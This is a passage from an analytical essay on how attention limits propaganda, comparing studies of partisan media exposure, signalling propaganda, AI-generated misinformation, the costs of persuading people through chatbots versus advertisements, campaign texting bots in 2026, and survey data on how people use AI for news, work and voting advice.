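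Many viewers learned from CNN, and some changed their minds. The viewers were about six percentage points more likely than the unpaid group to believe that many other countries had controlled COVID better than the United States, and about seven points more likely to support voting by post. An EGAP interview with the researchers also reports changes in which issues people considered important and in their overall political views. The effects were modest, but most participants were committed Republicans and an election was only weeks away.

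The study may even have underestimated the effects because, as Truth or Fiction notes, Broockman and Kalla never told viewers to stop watching Fox, and some recorded its programmes to watch later. But everyone in the study had been willing to join it, and people who would refuse to watch CNN at any price might also have been less open to what it reported.

When the payments ended, most of the viewers went back to Fox, and many of the effects faded. Getting their attention had been the main obstacle during the experiment, but a month of paid viewing did not create a new habit. By contrast, the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's study kept reading foreign news after their rewards stopped. The students had known little about the news they were missing, while the Fox viewers already knew about CNN and had decided against it. PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media have power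 partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives".

Buying attention this way is also expensive. At $15 an hour, 5.8 hours a week costs $87 per person, so paying a million people would cost $87 million a week. A government would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the effect to last, unless people came to like what they were watching.

Cheaper encouragement can sometimes get people to read news they would normally avoid. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) exposed people in Türkiye to online news from the other political side over seven months. Participants read more of the outlets they were assigned, and their views became somewhat more moderate. People in a country with heavily state-aligned media were therefore more open to unfamiliar sources than their usual habits might suggest.

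Some people get political news from the other side without any encouragement. In *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used viewing records instead of people's own reports and found that about one in seven Americans watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party made up over half of the channels' audiences. Broockman and Kalla argue that people get into the habit of watching a channel for reasons unrelated to politics, even if they do not fully share its slant. This weakens Arceneaux and Johnson's claim that partisan news mostly reaches people with settled opinions.

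### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

So far, success has meant getting people to take in a message and agree with it. Some political scientists think regimes often want something else. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Haifeng Huang argues that governments go on producing propaganda that citizens ignore or laugh at because the effort itself shows people how strong the government is.

The argument depends on propaganda using up more of a weak government's resources than a strong one's. Suppose that preventing protests is worth 4 to any government. A nationwide campaign of posters, compulsory classes and parades takes resources worth 2 from a strong government, which has plenty of money and obedient officials. It takes resources worth 6 from a weak government, which has to move staff from more urgent work and finds that many of them will not cooperate. Only the strong government gains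 by running the campaign, so citizens who see it can infer that the government is strong, and may decide that protesting is too dangerous. The content of the posters makes no difference. If the campaign took resources worth only 3 from a weak government, it would run the campaign too, and citizens would learn nothing about the government's strength.

Huang tested the theory with a survey of Chinese university students, who have to take courses in official ideology. Students with more exposure to this teaching were no more satisfied with the political system, but they were more likely to think the government was good at keeping control and less willing to join protests. This correlation fits the theory, but students who paid more attention to the courses may have been more cautious to begin with. In later survey experiments, Huang found that crude propaganda could make people think worse of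 the government and still discourage them from protesting. A regime might gain obedience this way while losing the support it would need if its power weakened.

Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) is about Syria under President Hafez al-Assad, whose government made claims about him that almost nobody believed, such as that he was the country's leading pharmacist. Syrians joked about these claims in private but repeated them in public. Wedeen argues that the regime only needed people to act *as if* they believed. Soldiers, for example, might have to describe flattering dreams about the president. Each person who took part gave others a reason to think that resistance was hopeless. The absurdity of the claims helped, because repeating something obviously false is a clearer sign of obedience than repeating something plausible.

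Wedeen based this on interviews, jokes, films and official ceremonies. They are good evidence that people complied without believing, but they cannot show how much the ceremonies added to compliance beyond the effect of fear of prison and the secret police, and few Syrians would have tested this by disobeying.

Under these theories, switching off protects people less. A Venezuelan who turned off the television when Chávez appeared on every channel missed the speech, but had already seen that he could take over every channel. For propaganda to signal power, people only need to notice that it exists, which takes far less attention than following an argument. Nobody measured whether cadenas worked this way, and the signal was presumably weaker than in Syria, because the Venezuelan opposition could still campaign and win votes.

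### Which limit mattered most

The table orders the cases from those in which attention was most clearly the bottleneck to those in which it mattered least.

| Case | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign news for students in Beijing | Attention | Strong: views changed once students had a reason to read |
| CNN for Fox News viewers | Attention | Strong for the month of payment, but many effects faded |
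| United Nations campaign in Cincinnati | Attention | Moderate: most residents ignored it, so its power to persuade is unknown |
| Chávez's cadenas, among opponents | Attention, probably with acceptance close behind | Good for viewing, weak for persuasion |
| Nazi election broadcasts in 1933 | Access to a radio | Moderate: the campaign's main targets seldom owned one |
| Entertaining nationalist videos in China | Acceptance | Fairly strong: viewers became angrier at foreign countries but no happier with their government |
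| Antisemitic radio in more tolerant German towns | Acceptance | Moderate: the broadcasts appear to have backfired |
| RTLM in Rwanda | Unclear | Disputed: the station may have directed killers more than it persuaded them |
| The cult of Assad in Syria | Neither | Mostly interviews and observation |

In the two clearest cases for the importance of attention, the students and the Fox viewers received news that their usual sources had left out, so they had a lot to learn. Most official propaganda lacks this advantage. Chávez's opponents already knew what he stood for, and a German who had Jewish friends had reason to distrust what the radio said about them. As in Zaller's model, more exposure is likely to change people's views most when they have heard little about a subject and have no strong feelings about it.

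## AI propaganda and persuasive chatbots that must find an audience

Generative AI can write articles, posts and personal messages for almost nothing. This helps a propagandist only if the cost of producing messages limited their effect, and in many of the earlier cases it did not. The organisers in Cincinnati had plenty of literature about the United Nations, but too few residents wanted to read it.

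### More messages for the same amount of attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people's demand for misinformation limits how much of it they consume. They therefore expected consumption to rise little, even if AI produced the flood of misinformation that many commentators predicted in the year after ChatGPT's release.

More supply would matter if misinformation were scarce or if many people wanted stories they could not find, but neither seems to be true. Misinformation is already cheap to make and usually free to read, and many posts go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users have the same access to it as everyone else, but they are more likely to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans.

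Suppose 50 of the 1,000 articles published on a subject each day are propaganda, and AI lets the propagandist publish 500 instead. If people picked articles at random, propaganda's share of their reading would rise from 5 percent to about 34 percent. But most people get their news from the same few large outlets, so the extra 450 articles mainly compete for the people who were already reading the first 50.

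Better writing has the same limit, because people who never open a site cannot notice that its articles have improved. AI can also help reliable outlets, which have far more readers. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. AI can tailor a message to each reader, but it does not make the message cheaper to deliver.

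In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the argument after the 2024 elections, when the predicted wave of AI manipulation had not had the effects people feared. They stress how little even expensive campaigning achieves. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the 2024 American presidential election, yet a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising put the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. These experiments are good evidence that more content would achieve little, but they don't show that inattention is the reason, because they cannot separate people who ignored an advertisement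 from people who rejected it.

Most of the evidence for the demand argument also comes from rich democracies with competitive media, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. The argument applies less well to flooding, which does not depend on anyone believing the material. Chinese officials, for example, wrote hundreds of millions of distracting posts a year, and AI could have helped them do it.

Conversation is a better counterexample because a human persuader can hold only a few conversations at a time, whereas an article takes the same work to write whether ten people read it or ten million. Campaigns have never had enough canvassers to talk at length with every voter, so this kind of persuasion was in short supply. In a 2023 footnote, Simon and colleagues wondered whether chatbots posing as real people could form relationships with social media users and then feed them misinformation, but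 they set the idea aside as speculation. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI for two-way conversations with the public.

A chatbot can replace a canvasser, but someone still has to talk to it. That takes more effort than reading an article or seeing an advertisement, because the person has to keep replying for the conversation to continue.

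### Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues studied whether chatbots persuade the people who talk to them and how many people will talk to them. To test persuasion, they ran two experiments with 10,417 participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

In the first experiment, a chatbot argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Other participants watched either a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case or an unrelated video. The chatbot sometimes introduced itself as an AI and sometimes as a teacher, which made no difference to the result. The typical participant wrote about 100 words.

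The researchers asked three questions about education benefits for illegal immigrants. On average, the chatbot raised the share of people giving the favourable answer by about 12 percentage points and the video by about 11. Five weeks later, both effects were about 5 points.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a newer AI model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The table shows how much each raised the share of people who agreed with its position, measured immediately afterwards.

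| Position | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for illegal immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Transgender people may use the restroom that matches their gender | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |
| No increase in the federal minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |

Chatbots and video advertisements were about equally persuasive across the three issues, though the advertisements did slightly better on transgender rights.

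Later models have been more persuasive than advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran similar experiments with 19,145 participants. Four models available in August 2025 raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The immigration comparison is more reliable, because a technical fault left the minimum wage advertisement blank and the researchers adapted a result from the earlier study instead. The researchers measured all these effects immediately, in people who had already agreed to take part.

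### Finding people who will talk

To find out how many people would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with one. The first campaign cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. It produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot.

The second campaign offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 248 took the survey. Most of those wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's opening line, which introduced the subject without making an argument. The other 102 wrote at least one message, and 73 of them wrote two or more. Even with the offer of payment, fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw the advertisement had even a minimal exchange of views.

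About 0.4 percent of the accounts reached by the first campaign messaged the chatbot, compared with 1.2 percent of people who saw the second, which offered a dollar. This suggests that the payment roughly tripled a very low response rate, but the comparison is imprecise because the campaigns ran a month apart with different advertisements.

Chen and colleagues used these tests to estimate the cost of persuading one person:

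cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

The chatbot "reaches" someone when that person writes at least one message. The Meta campaign that didn't pay people cost $3.63 for each such conversation, plus about 5 cents to run the AI model, or $3.68. If 5 in every 100 conversations produce a lasting supporter, as in the first experiment, each lasting supporter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. The same calculation gives $53 for the Meta campaign that paid people, and $48 for recruiting them through Prolific, where a conversation cost $2.39.

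The $53 figure includes people who wrote only one message. If only the 73 who wrote at least two had a real conversation, the cost rises to about $73.

Chen and colleagues used unskippable YouTube video advertisements as the comparison. Political consultants put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that an advertisement would have only 1 percent of its experimental effect in real life, which reduced the lasting gain from 5 points to 0.05 points, or one new supporter per 2,000 viewers. At 5 cents a view, each new supporter would cost $100.

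On these figures, the chatbot is cheaper. Chen and colleagues call the result a cost per persuaded voter, but their experiments measured support for policies, not how people voted.

### Why the cheaper method may be the advertisement

The $100 estimate depends heavily on the assumption that advertisements lose 99 percent of their effect outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer for the advertisement but assumed the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect.

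| Share of effect kept by advertisement | Share kept by chatbot | Cost per person, advertisement | Cost per person, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 1% | 14% | $100 | $340–$530 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |

With the experts' median, an advertisement persuades 7 people in 1,000 and costs about $7 per person persuaded, so advertisements become cheaper than every chatbot method. They would be cheaper even if they kept only a little more than 2 percent of their effect. At Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, the cost per person persuaded would fall to between $5 and $16 even if advertisements kept only 1 percent.

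There are reasons to expect advertisements to have little effect. The field experiments that Simon and Altay cite found almost no effect on people's choice of candidate, and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive campaigns are. People can also look away from a video they cannot skip, whereas someone typing answers to a chatbot must be paying some attention. A chatbot may therefore keep more of its effect than an advertisement does.

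The chatbot is unlikely to keep all of its effect. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the people they had recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those from Prolific. Even if an advertisement keeps just 1 percent of its effect, the chatbot must keep at least about half to three-quarters of its own to remain cheaper, depending on how the campaign recruits people. The experiments do not show which method is cheaper in practice, and the published estimate is probably too favourable to the chatbot.

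The chatbot is also harder to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5 percent of them would add only 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and 57,000 supporters, or about 1 in 2,300 of the people who saw it. The video persuades 1 in 2,000 viewers under the harshest assumption and 1 in 143 under the experts' median.

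A more persuasive model would improve the chatbot's figure only modestly. If it were one and a half times as persuasive, roughly the chatbot's lead over the immigration advertisement in the later study, it would win over about 1 in 1,500. If one in ten people who saw the invitation talked to it, even the original chatbot would win over 1 in 200. Campaigns would therefore gain more from increasing attention to this kind of chatbot than from making it more persuasive, if they can find a way to do so. Offering people a dollar did not bring the share who talked to it close to one in ten.

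### Beating experts in a paid conversation

The strongest results for AI persuasion come from people who had already agreed to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to compete with AI systems. The debaters chose which issues to argue about, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

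Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved participants 4.1 points further than they did.

These points measure distance on a scale, so an average shift of 13 points does not mean 13 new supporters per 100 people. Everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people may have moved a long way. The 13 points therefore cannot replace the 5 percent in the cost calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the people who changed sides. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

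The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. This advantage is hard to use on an inattentive audience, because a participant in a typical conversation of six exchanges would have had to read more than 1,700 words from the AI.

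Participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour, which helps explain why they kept reading. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a typical one cost about £2.80 in participant pay alone. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

The AI's effect had also mostly faded, to 1.9 points, by the September 2026 follow-up, a median of ten months after the conversations. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

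An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is impressive for one short conversation. But a campaign that needed the full effect on election day would have to talk to people shortly beforehand or keep talking to them, and it would need their attention again each time. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### Campaign chatbots in 2026

American campaigns tested the demand for such conversations by using chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 elections. According to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Until then, the campaign is still sending voters a message they didn't ask for.

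One of the largest chatbot efforts supported Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The group running it texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures for Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, and for Vector Political, a firm that runs chatbots for several campaigns. TelcoNews reports on a campaign focused on Washington.

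| Campaign | Texts or recipients | Responses or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | Over 1.1 million | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |
| Ace Parsi | 23,000 | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Washington-focused campaign | Nearly 71,000 | Not given | 2% |

These figures come from campaigns and companies with an interest in making the technology look successful, and they do not all count the same thing, but they are close to the response Chen and colleagues got on Meta. The companies behind the Washington-focused campaign claimed a peak response rate of 4.77 percent, which would mean that more than 95 percent of people did not respond.

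The definition also matters for Vector Political's figures. The firm told Javaid that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, which would mean at least 125,000 responses to the 2.5 million texts it had sent by July. But it counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Many of the responses may have been requests to stop, or the firm may have texted the same people several times.

The firm told CBS News that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply continue for at least an hour. One woman told its chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, and said she had never told anyone before. If the percentage applies to all 35,000 conversations, more than 3 million texts led to between 3,500 and 7,000 conversations of that length. An hour of texting can include long pauses, so it is not necessarily an hour of attention.

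Because so few people reply, AI saves less labour than its ability to hold thousands of conversations suggests. If Parsi's 400 conversations had each taken 14 minutes, volunteers could have handled them in about 93 hours. The Wisconsin conversations would have taken about 2,300 hours, or a full working week for 58 people. Saving that time is useful, especially for a poorly funded candidate, but most voters who received a text would not have talked to a volunteer either.

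The chatbot probably persuaded few people. If 5 percent of the Wisconsin conversations had produced a lasting supporter, it would have won over about 500 people. That may be an overestimate, because the 5 percent figure comes from opinions about a policy, and choices between candidates are usually harder to change. Taylor won easily, so her victory is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect.

In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and chatbots supporting Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him, according to CBS News. These are average shifts in feeling, not votes, and the participants had signed up for the study.

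Campaign texts may also lose some of the advantage AI had over the debaters. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos supplied the Wisconsin chatbot, told Javaid that long political texts are finished. Convos advises campaigns to have the bot write a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question. Short messages may get more replies, but they leave less room for the information that made AI so persuasive in longer conversations.

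Some people resist the channel itself. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI should not be used to "rescue channels that people already hate". A voter in Ohio described getting up to five political texts a day with no idea who was behind them. If cheap AI leads more campaigns to send texts, each text may get fewer replies. The use of AI may also put some people off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), based on research in the United States and Britain, reports a penalty for campaigns that use it.

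But Alter also told CBS News that some voters who would not open the door to a canvasser might talk to a chatbot. Campaigns can learn from these voters even if the chatbot changes no minds. Convos scores each person from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate, and Parsi called people it had rated as strongly opposed to him.

A campaign text can also lead to a conversation later. In KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Carroll says that recipients can reply to the same number at any time during the campaign. A voter who ignores the first text but writes back in the week of the election to ask about taxes has chosen to consult the chatbot, and so has a reason to read the answer.

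## AI systems people open for search, work and company

In 2026 Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia had to text thousands of people to start a few hundred conversations. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* describes how Adam Johnson, who lives in the same state, spent hours one September evening talking through his ballot with ChatGPT. No campaign had to find him or pay him, since he already used ChatGPT to plan meals and look for work.

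Texts, advertisements and broadcasts are push channels, where the sender decides what to send and when, while search engines and chatbots are pull channels, which respond to users' requests. A company or government that controls a popular pull channel does not have to pay for attention. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, recruiting people made up nearly all the cost of each conversation, and that cost does not arise when users come with their own questions.

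In return, the sender gives up control of the subject. Chávez could interrupt a soap opera to talk about an election, but a user who asked a chatbot for a pancake recipe and got a talk about an election would think it was broken. Political content can reach users of a pull channel when they ask for it or as part of an answer about something else.

### How many people use AI, and for what

The most detailed American figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. In most questions, Pew asked whether people "ever" did something, so a person who had tried it a few times could say yes.

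| What people said they do | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Ever read AI summaries at the top of search results | 60% |
| Ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot | 49% |
| Use a chatbot at least once a day | 24% |
| Ever use one to search for information | 42% |
| Ever use one for tasks at work | 38% of people in paid work |
| Ever use one to get news | 13% |
| Ever use one for emotional support or advice | 10% |
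| Ever use one for companionship | 4% |

The other half of American adults do not use chatbots. Six in ten of them gave lack of interest as a major reason, and two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users worldwide in July 2025. By 2 November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, a figure that the investor-research site Sacra attributes to an OpenAI executive. *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) reports over 900 million monthly users for the Gemini chatbot app and over 1 billion for AI Mode, a conversational version of Google search. AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users. Adding these figures would count many people several times, and even a single product's total counts some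 people twice because they have two accounts.

### Search

People who decide to search often end up consulting AI without having decided to. Google puts an AI summary above the links, and users who don't want it have to scroll past. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, predicts that most voters who get political information this way will "just think they Googled something." Young adults are the most likely to read the summaries, with 72 percent of people aged 18 to 29 doing so, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

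Search also brings news to many more people than chatbots do. In Verasight's July 2026 survey, *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 75 percent of American adults said they got news from search engines at least sometimes, compared with 19 percent for chatbots. But not all of those searches show AI summaries. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google turns them off for some kinds of news, particularly breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. For example, a search for the latest on the Iran war brought up newspaper articles, while a question about its background could bring up an AI summary.

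Going to a chatbot for news is more deliberate. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10 percent of people had used one for news in the past week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and 1 percent called AI their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reported no growth in Britain or the United States.

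The people who used chatbots for news were mostly those who already followed it. Among people extremely interested in news, 19 percent used chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of those not very interested. They most commonly asked follow-up questions, which usually means they had already seen the story elsewhere.

Estimates of how many Americans get news from chatbots depend heavily on the survey's wording. In August 2025, Pew Research Center offered people the answers "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never", and 25 percent gave an answer other than "never". Six months later, when Gottfried and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, only 13 percent said they used chatbots for news. The difference probably reflects the answer choices rather than a drop in use, because people who had used chatbots for news once or twice could choose "rarely" in the first survey but would have answered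 "no" in the second. In May 2026, Gallup asked how much people relied on AI for news, and 7 percent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

### Work and school

At work, the employee usually starts the exchange, but someone else has set the task. Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages. In June 2025, 27 percent were about work. Writing made up 40 percent of the work messages, and about two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise text the user had supplied. Someone who pastes in a sales report and asks for a shorter version is unlikely to come across political content.

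Some jobs involve public affairs. A housing officer may have to summarise a bill on rent control, and a charity worker may need the arguments for and against a benefit cut. If they asked an AI system for help, they would read the answer carefully even if politics bored them, because their work depends on it. Work is therefore an unusual way for political information to reach people who would never choose to read political news.

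Schoolwork can have the same effect, because a student with an essay due on immigration has to read about immigration. Education accounted for about a fifth of the conversations in Google's data, and a tenth of ChatGPT messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. Chatterji and colleagues also found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults.

People may find it harder to do without AI at work than elsewhere. Iscenko and colleagues cite research that found employer encouragement was the best predictor of whether people used it. An employee whose company has paid for one assistant may not be free to use another, and may fall behind colleagues by using none. This pressure is milder than the pressure on Chinese officials to use Xuexi Qiangguo, and its purpose is to get work done, so employees have less reason to fake their use.

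Both usage studies probably understate the use of AI for work because they leave out the versions that companies buy for their staff. They also do not report how many work requests concern public affairs.

### Company

Far fewer people open a chatbot for company. The survey figures of 10 percent for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship may be low, since some people will be embarrassed to admit it. But usage records also suggest that company is a small part of how people use general-purpose chatbots. Only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were games and role play. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with another researcher's finding that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. That ranking came from posts on sites such as Reddit, where people may be more inclined to write about an AI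 friend than about routine work.

ChatGPT's records don't cover people's use of apps designed for companionship. One of the best known is Character.ai, where users talk to invented characters. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 3 percent of American adults said they used it.

Users start these conversations to talk about themselves, so politics mostly comes up incidentally. A personal subject can easily become a political one, as it did for the woman who told a campaign's chatbot about her parents' racism. Someone worried about losing a job might go on to talk about immigration or taxes. The usage figures don't show how often this happens.

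An AI companion is probably harder to replace than an AI used for search or work. A person who dislikes a search summary can open a website, but someone who stops using a chatbot they have confided in for months would lose a listener that seems to know them. So companions may have a small audience but hold its attention for longer, much as Coughlin held the attention of listeners who wrote to him.

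### Voters who asked a chatbot

Elections give people a reason to ask AI systems about politics, and several surveys have tried to count those who do. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) gives figures for the Netherlands and Britain. For the American midterms, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults taken three weeks before the vote, and Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters. The news site Lebanon24 describes another survey, which the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic group, ran with researchers from the Carter Center.

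| Election | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch parliament, October 2025 | Planned to use a chatbot's voting advice | 10% of citizens |
| British local elections, May 2026 | Open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote | About 14% of voters |
| British local elections, May 2026 | Had already done so | Nearly 5% of voters |
| US midterms, asked in May 2026 | Planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% of registered voters |
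| US midterms, asked 12–18 October 2026 | Were using chatbots for election information | 8% of adults |
| US midterms, citizenship group's survey | Had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor | 25% of Americans |

About three times as many British voters were open to the idea as had acted on it, which shows that intentions can far exceed behaviour. The Dutch figure also reflects only what people planned to do.

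The two American results from the campaign are harder to reconcile. Part of the difference may be timing, since the citizenship group's figure had risen from 14 percent two weeks earlier. The group also asked about particular tasks, which can remind people of things they would forget if asked about "election information" in general. Pew's wording is simpler and its sample is large, so 8 percent is probably the better estimate for mid-October, though more people may have turned to chatbots by election day.

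Most of those people wanted facts. In the Pew survey, 76 percent of them had asked where candidates stood on the issues, and 71 percent had checked something they had heard elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, had asked for suggestions about how to vote.

People who already use chatbots regularly may turn to them for voting advice when invited to discuss an election. In October 2026, Yale researchers invited about 2,500 weekly users to ask one of four chatbots questions about the election, and 36 percent asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The study recruited only regular users and gave them a reason to talk about the election, so its figure is weak evidence about voters in general.

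The Yale study also found that chatbots often recommended a candidate once users had explained their views. ChatGPT named one in 79 percent of these conversations and Claude in 40 percent. When users asked for a recommendation without describing their views, only Grok regularly named a candidate, in 14 percent of conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), people were much more likely to ask its chatbot Claude to help them decide about judges and ballot measures, which few journalists cover, than about better-known races. One Nashville voter told NPR that he used chatbots for local candidates but not for the House or Senate. Zaller's model predicts that voters resist messages least in contests they know little about. Chatbots could therefore matter in the election of a county judge even if few people consult them about the presidency.

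### From weekly users to political conversations

Surveys record how many people have ever asked about politics, but not how much of their use is political. Two analyses of American conversations with Claude give very different estimates of that share. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used data that assigned each conversation a main topic, and politics was the main topic of about 0.5 percent in April and May 2026, roughly the same as home furnishing. Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations from 21 to 27 September counted any that touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and found 5.75 percent, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). This broader definition includes coursework and professional research as well as news and candidates.

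With these shares it is possible to make a rough estimate for ChatGPT in an ordinary week. It needs five assumptions:

1. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users.
2. Each sends 26 messages a week, the average in July 2025 (18 billion messages from 700 million users).
3. A conversation contains about five messages from the user. This is a guess. It gives each user about five conversations a week, or 6 billion in total.
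4. ChatGPT users around the world bring up politics as often as American Claude users do.
5. Anyone who discusses politics in a given week does so in three conversations. This is also a guess, based on the evidence that a fairly small group of interested people accounts for much of the use.

| What counts as political | Share of conversations | Political conversations a week | People having them | Share of weekly users |
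|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics is the main topic | 0.5% | 30 million | 10 million | 0.8% |
| Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | 345 million | 115 million | 9.6% |

On the narrow definition, fewer than 1 in 100 users discuss politics with ChatGPT in a week. That is far below the roughly 1 in 9 users who would have to read slanted political content for the imaginary government's popular app to match its radio station. On the broad definition, the share is close to 1 in 10. That would almost be enough, but only if all those answers were slanted and a homework question about housing policy were as useful for propaganda as a question about a candidate.

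Every total in the table would halve if a typical conversation contained ten messages from the user instead of the five guessed here. The other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Chatterji and colleagues found that people sent more messages the longer they had been using ChatGPT, so 26 a week may now be too low. Claude's users also do much more programming than ChatGPT's, so a smaller share of their conversations may be about politics.

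People report using AI for politics more than the table suggests. In September 2025, about 24 percent of American adults said they used AI at least once a week to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025). If people exaggerate this use threefold, as they did with television news in Prior's comparison, the true figure is about 8 percent, near the table's upper estimate.

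Even the lower estimate, thirty million conversations a week, is large by the standards of political campaigning. It is more than 800 times the total number that Vector Political's texts produced, though the AI conversations are spread across the world and across every political subject.

An election can also quickly increase the share of AI conversations that are about politics. Conversations about elections or voting rose from 0.51 percent of American Claude conversations in late September to more than 5 percent on Election Day, when about 10 percent touched on politics of any kind. Smaller contests have less effect. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

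### Whether AI enlarges the audience for politics

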